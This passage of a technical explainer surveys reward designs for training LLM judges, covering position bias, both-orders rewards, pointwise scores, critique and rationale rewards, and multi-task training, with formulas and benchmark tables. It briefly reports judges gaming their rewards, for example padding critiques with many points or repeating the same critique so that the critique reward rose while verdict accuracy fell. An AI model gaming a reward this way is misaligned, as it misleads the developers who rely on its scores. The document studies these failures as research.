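The simplest reward for a judge is 1 if the verdict l̂ matches the label l and 0 otherwise. J1's main models trained on this reward, written R_correct in the formulas below. It also rewards lucky guesses and a preference for the answer in a certain position, so developers have tried adding terms that reduce the reward for such habits.

### Position bias and the both-orders reward

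A judge that always picks the first answer is right whenever the better answer happens to come first. If that is so in half the training examples, the judge earns 0.5 on average, as much as it would by guessing. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a stricter reward. They put both orders of each pair, (a, b) and (b, a), into the same training batch and gave a reward only if the judge was right both times:

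$$R_{\text{both}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l}(a,b) = l \text{ and } \hat{l}(b,a) = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table works out the average reward for four kinds of judge.

| Behaviour of the judge | Correctness reward | Both-orders reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guesses afresh each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right in both orders on 60% of pairs, picks the first answer on the rest | 0.8 | 0.6 |
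| Right in both orders on 80% of pairs, wrong in both on the rest | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The correctness reward can't distinguish between the last two judges, although only one of them ignores position. The both-orders reward can, but it gives nothing for consistency alone. A judge that is wrong in both orders gets zero, just like one that changes its verdict.

The results below are for 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness, whose labels come from checking the answers. A verdict flip is a pair of answers for which the judge's verdict changes when their order is reversed.

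| Judge | Accuracy in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Llama | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| EvalPlanner | 53.0 | 37.3 | 25.7 |
| J1, each pair in one random order | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| J1, each pair in both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1, with the both-orders reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Showing the judge both orders, without changing the reward, made almost no difference on this benchmark. Changing the reward raised position-consistent accuracy from 39.1 to 43.9 and cut flips from 36.8% to 28.7%, while accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2 to 58.4. The remaining pairs, which the judge got wrong in both orders, along with any unreadable verdicts, rose from about 24% to 27%. So of the 8-point drop in flips, roughly 5 points became correct verdicts and 3 became consistent mistakes.

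The flip rate means little by itself. EvalPlanner flipped less often than any version of J1 in the table, but by the same subtraction, it failed 37% of pairs in both orders.

On JudgeBench, the both-orders reward raised position-consistent accuracy from 42.0 to 45.4, which could be chance on such a small benchmark. Accuracy in the two answer orders was 63.1 and 51.4 before the change, and 52.3 and 64.6 after it. The gap stayed at about 12 points but reversed direction, so the judge may simply have become biased towards the other position.

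The order of the answers can sway other judges trained with reinforcement learning even more. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares results before and after swapping the answers in every pair in a benchmark. RRM-7B, a reasoning judge, scored 75.8 in one order and 29.6 in the other on PPE's instruction-following questions, an average of 52.7, which is barely better than guessing. A 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 81.8 and 69.9 on InfoBench, another test of instruction following. The paper randomises the order of the answers when collecting rewards. This stops the bias from consistently favouring one answer, but turns it into noise rather than removing it.

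According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. This is common in policy training, where the judge compares several answers from one model to the same prompt.

A severe position bias is also hard for GRPO to correct. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in all five rollouts for each order of a pair. The five rollouts with the better answer first all earn 1, and the other five all earn 0. Rewards within each group are identical, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing. The both-orders reward doesn't help, because all ten rollouts then earn 0. If the ten rollouts formed a single group under the correctness reward, the mean would be 0.5, giving the correct ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware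 GRPO* (2026) uses advantages that compare outputs across different orderings of the options, and a reward for consistency. The method suits tasks with a fixed set of options, such as multiple-choice questions and pairwise judging.

### Scoring each answer separately

Pointwise judging removes the order of the answers as a source of bias, but J1's training pairs record only which answer is better, so there is no correct score to train on. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair into two prompts, had the judge score each answer from 0 to 10, and compared the scores s afterwards:

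$$R_{\text{point}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(\text{better answer}) > s(\text{worse answer}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pointwise judge with 8 billion parameters gave the better answer a higher score on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and gave both answers the same score on 9.4%. Part of the advantage over pairwise judging was present before training. The untrained Llama model scored 42.9, with 25.1% ties, when it judged pointwise and 30.2 when it judged pairs.

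The pointwise judge's 53.8% isn't directly comparable with the 43.9% of the best pairwise J1, because the pairwise judge has to be right in both answer orders to count as correct, and the pointwise judge only once. Breaking the pointwise judge's ties at random makes the comparison fairer. This adds half of its 9.4% tie rate and brings it to 58.5%, level with the pairwise judge's single-order accuracies of 58.4% and 58.2%. At 70 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 71.9% for the pointwise judge, against 72.9% and 72.3% for the pairwise one. Pointwise scoring therefore doesn't seem to make the judge better at telling good answers from bad. Its uncertainty appears as ties, which favour neither answer, whereas an uncertain pairwise judge might reward an answer because of its position. Averaging the scores from several runs breaks many of the ties.

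Whitehouse and colleagues call pointwise judges consistent by design, which is true with respect to the order of the answers, but the order of other lists in the prompt may still affect the verdict. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines prompts that list a description for each possible score, and defines position bias as a systematic preference for options at particular places in that list. Its remedy is to run the judge several times with the list rearranged, so that each score appears equally often in each place.

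R_point also does not fix the scale of the scores. A judge that gives 6 and 5 gets the same reward as one that gives 9 and 2, and nothing in the reward makes a 6 mean the same thing from one prompt to the next.

### Valid format and penalties for error

A format term adds a reward or penalty for the format of the judge's output, so that an unreadable verdict no longer scores the same as a readable wrong one. An error penalty gives wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of zero. Whitehouse and colleagues tried both on the 8-billion-parameter J1. Their format term checked whether the reasoning was between the required tags.

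| Benchmark | Correctness only | With penalty for error | With format reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Preference | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.2 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the penalty and the format reward both slightly reduce performance. But the results are mixed, since the penalty did better on JudgeBench and the format reward did better on FollowBenchEval.

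The penalty should have no effect under basic GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, so stretching or shifting a two-valued reward doesn't change the advantages. If five of eight verdicts are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29, whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1. The differences between the first two columns may therefore mostly reflect variation between training runs. They are 0.1 points on PPE Correctness, 2.6 on RM-Bench and 6.3 on the small FollowBenchEval. Even with that much variation, the 8-point drop in flips on PPE Correctness still looks like a real effect of the both-orders reward.

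The exact reward values matter when a verdict can be correct, wrong or unreadable. If a wrong verdict earns −1 and an unreadable one earns 0, a judge that is usually wrong on some kind of pair gets a higher reward on those pairs by writing unreadable verdicts. Designs with a format penalty avoid this by giving unreadable verdicts the lowest reward.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges first to imitate a stronger model's reasoning and then with GRPO. After the first stage, 5–10% of outputs were malformed, for example because the text repeated endlessly. GRPO reduced this to under 1%, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement from this second stage to better formatting.

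### Closeness to a target score

The judges in that experiment score one answer at a time, from 0 to 9. The target s is the score that gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, gave the same answer. For a predicted score ŝ, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has no valid score} \\[4pt] \dfrac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the target is 7, a guess of 7 earns 1, a guess of 5 earns (81 − 4)/81 ≈ 0.95, and a guess of 0 earns (81 − 49)/81 ≈ 0.40.

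The alternative is to reward only an exact match. *ROBOJUDGE* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a judge of generated videos of robots and human hands. The judge rates from 1 to 5 how physically plausible a video is and how well it follows the instruction. If the correct score is 5, a guess of 4 gets a reward of 0, the same as a guess of 1. Three commercial models drafted the training scores, and human annotators reviewed and revised them.

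GRPO also changes the effect of the reward design, because it uses only the differences in reward within the group. In the table, the judge scores an answer in eight rollouts, and the target score is 7.

| Predicted score | Rollouts | Squared-error reward | Advantage | Exact-match reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 | 1.00 | +0.82 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 6 or 8 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.77 |
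| 5 | 1 | 0.95 | −2.45 | 0 | −0.77 |

The squared-error rewards are all between 0.95 and 1, but GRPO's rescaling strongly penalises the guess of 5 and does not penalise the near misses. The exact-match reward penalises the near misses as much as the guess of 5.

When the judge is unsure, its best guess also depends on which of the two rewards is used. Suppose the target has a 50% chance of being 9, a 30% chance of being 3 and a 20% chance of being 2. The average is 5.8, so the best guess under squared error is 6, with an expected reward of 0.87 compared with 0.75 for a guess of 9. Under exact match, the best guess is 9, with an expected reward of 0.5, and a guess of 6 gets no reward. Squared error therefore moves uncertain scores towards the middle of the scale, while exact match leads the judge to choose the most likely score, even when it could be far off.

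Malformed outputs can obscure the squared-error signal. If the rollout that guessed 5 had instead produced no valid score, it would have received a reward of −1. The exact guesses would then get an advantage of +0.39 and the near misses +0.37, so GRPO would hardly distinguish between them. If each output independently has a 5–10% chance of being malformed, 34–57% of groups of eight contain at least one malformed output. This may partly explain why GRPO mostly taught these judges to finish their output properly.

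*ROBOJUDGE* reports that its trained judge's scores correlated at 0.719 with human ratings, up from 0.401 for the base model. That gain includes the effect of supervised training, and the two papers differ in task, scale and source of labels, so their results don't show which reward is better.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

All of these terms depend only on the judge's conclusion, not its explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this matters more for judging than for mathematics, because a pairwise judge can be right half the time by guessing between two options, while a wrong method in mathematics rarely leads to the right number.

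In one example, a user asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. The judge says that both answers are factually correct and prefers answer A for its structure. The human annotator also prefers A, but does so because B blames the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness, which the annotator considers inaccurate. The judge earns the full correctness reward because its preference matches the annotator's, even though its critique missed the error.

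The researchers used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between answers and wrote down why, to measure what share of a judge's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one, and a critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the annotator's main points well enough. The share was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. Some of these critiques may have given good reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

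Rewarding good critiques requires a way to recognise them. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested several methods on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini agreed with 49% of the labels when it judged the critiques without a human critique for comparison, and with 86% when it compared their main points with those in the human critique. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that accuracy depends mostly on the human critique.

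Their measure of similarity is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's points that match a human point) and recall (the share of human points that the judge found). A critique passes if F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the annotator made three main points. A judge that makes four points and matches two has an F1 of 0.57 and passes. A judge that makes six points and matches two has an F1 of 0.44 and fails. The full reward is

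$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

where R_process is 1 for a critique that passes and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is especially useful when the judge gets every rollout right. The correctness reward then gives no advantages at all. With the bonus, if four of eight correct rollouts have a good critique, those four get +1 and the others −1. This holds for any λ above zero, because GRPO divides it out. λ affects the advantages only in groups that also contain wrong or unreadable verdicts.

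Few datasets contain written human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM learns from the examples with human critiques and supplies the bonus for the others. Because the judge's critiques change during training, a fixed MetaRM became less accurate, so the researchers updated it at every step. Giving the bonus only on examples with human critiques, and the plain correctness reward on the others, worked worse than using the correctness reward for every example.

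The judges trained on 164,000 pairs. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3, whose labels are human choices, and their average over seven test sets.

| Training reward | HelpSteer3 | Average of seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdict only | 71.3 | 61.6 |
| Critique bonus for wrong verdicts too | 73.0 | 62.8 |
| Critique bonus for right verdicts only | 73.8 | 63.4 |

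The paper gives the last average as 64.8, but the seven columns average 63.4. Rewarding critiques therefore improves the average by about 1.9 points, not the 3.2 calculated from the paper's reported averages. The gain is small, but it is more convincing because it appears on all seven test sets. The judge rewarded for its critiques used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often, than the judge trained on verdicts alone. The extra scoring made each training step about 26% slower.

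The critique reward also created new ways for the judge to score well without judging better. When the researchers rewarded only recall, the judge learned to produce a large number of points so that some would match, and its benchmark accuracy fell. When they used F1, long training runs led the judge to repeat the same critique, and its critique reward rose while its verdict reward fell. In response, the researchers instructed the model that compares critiques to check for repetition first.

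### Do judges' reasons match people's?

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the reasons 19 models gave for their judgements matched those of human annotators. They used GPT-5 to break each annotator's explanation in examples from HelpSteer3 into separate, specific reasons. Each judge then listed its five most important reasons, and a Qwen model matched them one to one with the human ones. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovered.

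The best models scored only about 0.4. A perfect score isn't realistic, because two people who prefer the same answer often have different reasons, and because some examples had up to seven human reasons while the judge could list at most five. Comparing models is more informative, since OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

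One prompt asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred answer B. The annotator faulted A for leaving out the product's name and running over 100 characters, and o3 found both faults. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for labelling its slogans "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check the length of either answer. Of the annotator's four reasons, o3 matched three and o3-mini matched none.

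The matching depends on a language model, but replacing the Qwen model with DeepSeek-R1 gave almost the same scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that phrase usually means a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and these tests don't involve pretence.

They also turned the measure into a training reward, multiplying the correctness reward by average precision:

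$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \times \frac{1}{|R_h|} \sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}(k)$$

Here |R_h| is the number of human reasons, P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match, and 𝟙(k) is 1 if the k-th reason matches and 0 otherwise. The formula encourages the judge to put its best reasons first. With four human reasons, a judge whose first and third reasons match earns (1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42, while one whose fourth and fifth reasons match earns (1/4 + 2/5)/4 ≈ 0.16.

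This reward differs from the bonus that Wang, Wang and colleagues used in two ways. First, a right verdict with no matching reasons earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict, so the judge must match some of the annotator's reasoning to earn any reward. Second, extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the reward, because a failed match adds zero to the sum. The researchers didn't fix the length of the list during training, so this reward seems to leave room for the padding that appeared when the other group rewarded recall.

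Training on verdicts alone lowered the judge's rationale consistency to 25%, while training with the combined reward brought it to 37%. The combined reward also raised accuracy to 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench, which the researchers put at 3 and 7 points above training on verdicts alone. The labels in both benchmarks are based on the content or correctness of the answers, so rewarding human-like reasons seems to have made the judge better at finding errors.

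A reward that only checked whether a judge's explanation matched its verdict would miss cases where people disagree with the verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human choices and written reasons for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, on five criteria including relevance and truthfulness. It tested twelve judges using prompts, with no further training. The judges often wrote reasons that supported their own verdict when that verdict differed from the annotators' choice, and asking for reasons didn't consistently bring verdicts closer to human choices.

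### Combining several rewards in JudgePanel

A reward with several terms needs a weight for each, and *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts these weights during training. Its judge, based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes out an imaginary panel discussion in which several speakers evaluate the answers and discuss them if they disagree. If they still can't agree, a final judge decides. The model first learned this format from about 8,500 discussions in which larger models had reached the same verdict as Chatbot Arena users.

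Four rewards then apply to each discussion. One checks the format, and the table shows the other three for a three-speaker discussion of a pair whose correct verdict is B.

| Course of the discussion | Outcome | Discussion quality | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All say B at once, verdict B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, A, B, then all change to B, verdict B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B, B, A, then all change to A, verdict A | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
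| All say A at once, verdict A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome reward gives partial credit for a wrong verdict if the right one appeared earlier in the judge's output. This signals where the judge went wrong, but it also gives an unsure judge an incentive to write speakers who disagree, because a wrong verdict receives at least 0.3 if any speaker started with the right one.

JudgePanel calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages with weights w_k. (Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another.) Every five steps, the method compares the average reward R̄_k with a target ρ_k and sets

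$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 + \alpha\,(\rho_k - \bar{R}_k)), \qquad w_k^{\text{new}} = 0.3\,w_k + 0.7\,\tilde{w}_k$$

where α is 0.5 if the average is below the target and 0.1 if it is above, and w̃_k has to stay between fixed limits. The outcome reward starts with a weight of 5 and a target of 0.95. If its average is 0.75, w̃ is 5 × 1.1 = 5.5 and the new weight is 5.35. The format reward starts at 2 with a target of 0.99. Even if every output is perfect, its weight falls only to about 1.999. The method therefore works mainly by raising the weight of rewards that lag behind, and hardly reduces those that the judge has already mastered.

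The ablation covers the training method and the individual rewards.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0 | 85.6 |
| Separate advantages, fixed weights | 89.7 | 85.0 |
| Separate advantages, adaptive weights (full method) | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| Full method without discussion quality | 88.2 | 84.7 |
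| Full method without efficiency | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Full method without format | 89.0 | 85.6 |

Adaptive weights helped in both settings, by 1.6 to 2.6 points. But on RewardBench, GRPO with fixed weights did worse than supervised training alone, and so did the full method when any one of the three rewards was removed. Either the method needs every part to beat supervised training, or its results vary a good deal by chance, and single training runs can't show which. Every version also keeps the outcome reward and at least two others. A run with the outcome reward alone would show whether the others help.

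As a further sign that the discussions are useful, Qian and colleagues report that when a speaker changed position, the final verdict was right 91.0% of the time on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench. They compare this with 50% for random changes. But the judge's overall accuracy on those benchmarks is 91.3% and 87.5%, so verdicts after a change of position were no more accurate than the rest. Cases where speakers disagree are probably harder, so it is unclear whether the discussion helped.

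None of the four rewards depends on whether the verdict stays the same when the two responses are swapped. JudgePanel still judged 68.0% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 54.7% for Skywork-Critic, a judge with 70 billion parameters. The comparison doesn't include the untrained Qwen3 model, so the consistency could come from the panel format, the training or the base model.

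## Training one judge on many tasks

A developer who needs to screen images for safety, compare chat answers and check mathematical solutions can train a separate judge for each task or one judge for all three. J1's training data mixed chat and mathematics, but its main models always gave the same kind of verdict. A multi-task judge may also have to handle different kinds of input and verdict.

Training one judge on many tasks is easier if all the tasks share a template. *mR3* (2025) describes a multilingual judge whose input always has a task description, the user's request, one or two answers, and a rubric. The output is always an explanation and a verdict, and only the form of the verdict changes with the task. A program can then compare each verdict with its label using the rule for that task.

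The developer pools the datasets and trains the judge to maximise its expected reward over the whole pool. If task k has n_k examples out of a total of N, and J_k(θ) is the average reward on that task alone, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,p,\,y)\,\sim\, D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_K}\big[R(\hat{y}, y)\big] \;=\; \max_{\theta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, J_k(\theta)$$

where x is the input, p the prompt for the task, y the label and ŷ the judge's verdict. Unless the developer resamples the data, a task with twice as many examples counts twice as much.

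### When tasks help or hinder each other

Training one judge on several tasks can help when the tasks share criteria. A judge that learns to notice deformed hands can use that skill to decide both whether an image looks like a real photograph and whether its contents make sense. But different tasks can also require conflicting updates to the same parameters.

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, work out where supervised training on two pooled datasets ends up. They approximate each loss by a quadratic curve. For a single parameter, their result reduces to

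$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w\,h_1\,\theta_1 + (1-w)\,h_2\,\theta_2}{w\,h_1 + (1-w)\,h_2}$$

Here θ_1 and θ_2 are the best values for each dataset alone, w is the first dataset's share of the pool, and h_1 and h_2 measure how steeply each loss rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. If the datasets are the same size, θ_1 and θ_2 are 0 and 10, and h_1 and h_2 are 9 and 1, joint training ends at 1, so a dataset can dominate without being larger. Pooling can also be harmless, because if one loss hardly depends on a parameter, that parameter can stay close to the best value for the other task.

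Under GRPO, a task's effect on the update also depends on its difficulty, and is small once the judge has nearly mastered the task. If a judge is right in a share q of its rollouts and the reward is 1 or 0, the average absolute advantage is 2√(q(1 − q)). That is 1.0 when the judge is right half the time, 0.6 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%. Tasks with unreliable labels keep a large effect because the judge can't learn to predict the noise.

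Training on a mixture of tasks may also cause problems outside judging. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mixtures of multiple-choice questions, open questions and ranked lists did no better in most cases than training on a single format. The researchers suspect that the open questions, which seldom produced a reward, made the overall reward signal less reliable.

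### Six image-judging tasks in one model

Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply the pooled objective to judges that take images as input. Their judge, MT-RL-Judge, starts from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters. They train it on six tasks, each requiring a yes-or-no verdict on one image. They describe the labels as human annotations.

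| Dataset | What the judge decides | Training examples | Test examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGIN naturalness | Whether the image looks like a real photograph | 4,839 | 605 |
| AGIN technical quality | Whether it is free of blur, noise and distortion | 4,839 | 605 |
| AGIN rationality | Whether the scene makes physical and logical sense | 4,839 | 605 |
| SeeTRUE | Whether a text matches the image | 5,544 | 693 |
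| ImageReward | Whether a text matches the image | 6,194 | 2,720 |
| UnsafeBench | Whether the image contains unsafe content | 7,298 | 2,037 |

The reward combines accuracy and format:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Each term is 1 or 0, so a verdict in the right format earns 1 if it is correct and α if it is wrong. Once every rollout follows the format, α has no effect on the advantages. The judge samples 20 rollouts per prompt.

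The researchers report Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" cases. This matters when one answer is much more common than the other. On the ImageReward test set, a judge that always answers yes would be right 78% of the time, but its Macro-F1 would be about 44.

They compared MT-RL-Judge with the untrained model, with supervised judges, and with judges trained by reinforcement learning on one dataset each. The last column here is the plain average of the six scores.

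| Judge | Naturalness | Technical quality | Rationality | SeeTRUE | ImageReward | UnsafeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 68.0 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 80.0 | 55.1 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Supervised, one task each | 78.6 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 65.0 | 90.3 | 78.2 |
| Supervised, pooled | 81.8 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 63.3 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, one task each | 80.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 65.1 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
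| MT-RL-Judge | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 65.0 | 85.2 | 79.7 |

In Wu and colleagues' results, MT-RL-Judge has the best score on two of the six datasets. It beats single-task reinforcement learning on three and loses to it on the other three, and its average is slightly below those of both single-task reinforcement learning and pooled supervised training. These results don't support their claim that MT-RL-Judge "consistently achieves the best overall performance". Most of the differences are also too small to mean much, since a score near 81 on 605 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

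Pooling raised the supervised judges' average by 1.7 points, mostly because of gains of 3 to 4 points on each of the three AGIN datasets. These datasets make up 43% of the pool and contain related questions about image quality, so shared criteria could plausibly explain the gains. Reinforcement learning on one AGIN dataset at a time did about as well as supervised training on the whole pool, and pooling barely improved its results.

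Pooling tasks with similar questions doesn't guarantee a benefit. The prompts for SeeTRUE and ImageReward are nearly identical, but supervised pooling raised the SeeTRUE score by 1.9 points and lowered the ImageReward score by 1.6. Their annotators may have had different standards for a match, in which case a judge that applied one standard to both would do badly on at least one of them. About 46% of SeeTRUE's training labels are negative, compared with 27% of ImageReward's.

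The largest difference between MT-RL-Judge and the pooled supervised judge is on UnsafeBench, where the supervised judge leads by 4.3 points. The test set has more than 2,000 images, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that supervised training memorised patterns shared by the training and test images. Another possible cause is that the supervised judges had to answer in one word, while the judges trained with reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning first. For some safety decisions, reasoning may not help, as with the supervised version of YuFeng-XGuard.

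Because of the difference in output, the table also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of reasoning. It does support the claim that one judge can replace six with an average drop of about 0.2 points. That may be reason enough to pool the tasks for a company that would otherwise have to run six copies of a 30-billion-parameter model.

### From single images to pairs

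The results are more striking when the verdict format changes. Wu and colleagues tested three of the models on MJ-Bench, where a judge chooses the better of two images. The training tasks covered the same two subjects, safety and the match between text and image, but they all used single images.

In the new format, MT-RL-Judge scored 82.2 on safety, compared with 73.1 for the untrained model and 49.4 for the pooled supervised judge. On text matching, the scores were 60.6, 59.4 and 55.8, in the same order. Supervised training made the judge worse than the untrained model on both tasks, while MT-RL-Judge improved on the untrained model by 9 points on safety and scored about the same on text matching.

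Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches the underlying criteria and supervised training teaches the format. But a judge trained only to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" about one image may have trouble producing any other verdict, even if it still recognises unsafe images. Supervised training on written reasoning would have been a fairer comparison. The test also leaves out the judges trained with reinforcement learning on a single dataset. If the one trained only on UnsafeBench had also scored about 82 on safety pairs, pooling the datasets would have contributed nothing to the transfer.

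Zangooei and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from pairs to single answers. They trained text judges based on Qwen3-8B only on pairs, using supervised examples that included reasoning, then had them judge single answers. The average Macro-F1 over six criteria was 75.9, compared with 74.5 before training. Little of what the judges learned carried over to single answers, but their performance didn't collapse. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison with the supervised image judge, but the result fits the idea that one-word answers caused much of that judge's failure.

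### Mixing verdict formats in text judges

Zangooei and colleagues tested whether judges meant to score single answers would improve if they were also trained on pairs. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. If the original contained a hallucination, for example, the new answer was meant to avoid it and otherwise stay as similar as possible. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two answers in both orders, and the researchers kept only pairs on which both verdicts agreed with the original label. The idea is that a judge can learn what decides the label more easily from a pair with one important difference than from unrelated answers, which differ in many ways.

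They trained a separate add-on to the model for each of the six criteria, so the mixture in this experiment is of formats, not subjects. All the scores are for judging single answers:

- 87.9 after training on single answers only
- 75.9 after training on pairs only
- 86.6 after training two judges separately and averaging their weights
- 90.4 after training one judge on both formats

Joint training had the highest average on every criterion. Its largest gain over single-answer training was in hallucination, where the average rose from 94.9 to 99.6. Prometheus 2, an earlier judge, did better with averaged weights than with joint training. Zangooei and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Prometheus 2 used separately collected datasets for the two formats, so the best parameters for one could be far from the best for the other. Zangooei and colleagues made their pairs from the single-answer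 examples, so training on both should change the judge's parameters in similar ways.

However, the 2.5-point gain may not come from the pairwise format, because joint training also gave the judge thousands of new answers with labels checked by a strong model. A judge trained on those same answers one at a time could have gained much of the same benefit, but the comparison doesn't include one. The experiments also use supervised training, so they don't show how GRPO would balance the two formats.

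Even without training, a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it sees answers alone or together. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) asked models to score answers in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5, and used the scores to predict which of two answers human raters had scored higher, or whether they had tied. Qwen3-4B was right 40.5% of the time when it scored each answer alone, and 57.1% when it saw both answers together and scored each of them. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 59.2%. Showing the models three scored examples instead of a second answer helped much less. A judge can therefore score answers separately, as in pointwise judging, and still benefit from seeing them together, as in pairwise judging. The researchers report that a multi-task judge based on Llama 4 Scout and trained with reinforcement learning had the strongest overall results.

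Ranked lists of answers can provide even more information. *RewardAnything* (2025) replaced listwise training data with pairs in an ablation, and the judge's accuracy fell to about 73%. The researchers argue that ranking several answers together teaches a judge finer distinctions.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained one judge on all three formats. TIR-Judge can write and run Python code before giving its verdict. Its training set of about 26,000 examples combines human preferences with pairs labelled by answer keys and rule checks. For single answers and pairs, the correctness reward R_c works as it did for J1, and a listwise judgement earns 1 if it picks the best answer. The full reward is

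$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format and acceptable tool use}]\big)$$

A correct verdict with faulty code therefore earns only 0.1. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, by contrast, the judge gets the full reward only if it uses no code.

The 8-billion-parameter version trained without outputs from a stronger model improved on PPE Correctness from 61.1 to 70.3 when scoring single answers and from 65.5 to 75.7 when comparing pairs. Giving the untrained model the same code tool made it worse at scoring single answers (56.7) and hardly changed its accuracy on pairs (65.7). In the listwise format, TIR-Judge scored 73.4 on RewardBench 2, compared with 76.5 for Claude Opus 4, the leader at the time. One model can learn all three formats, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare it with judges trained on one format each, so it isn't clear whether training on one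 format improved accuracy on the others.

### Solving problems and judging answers

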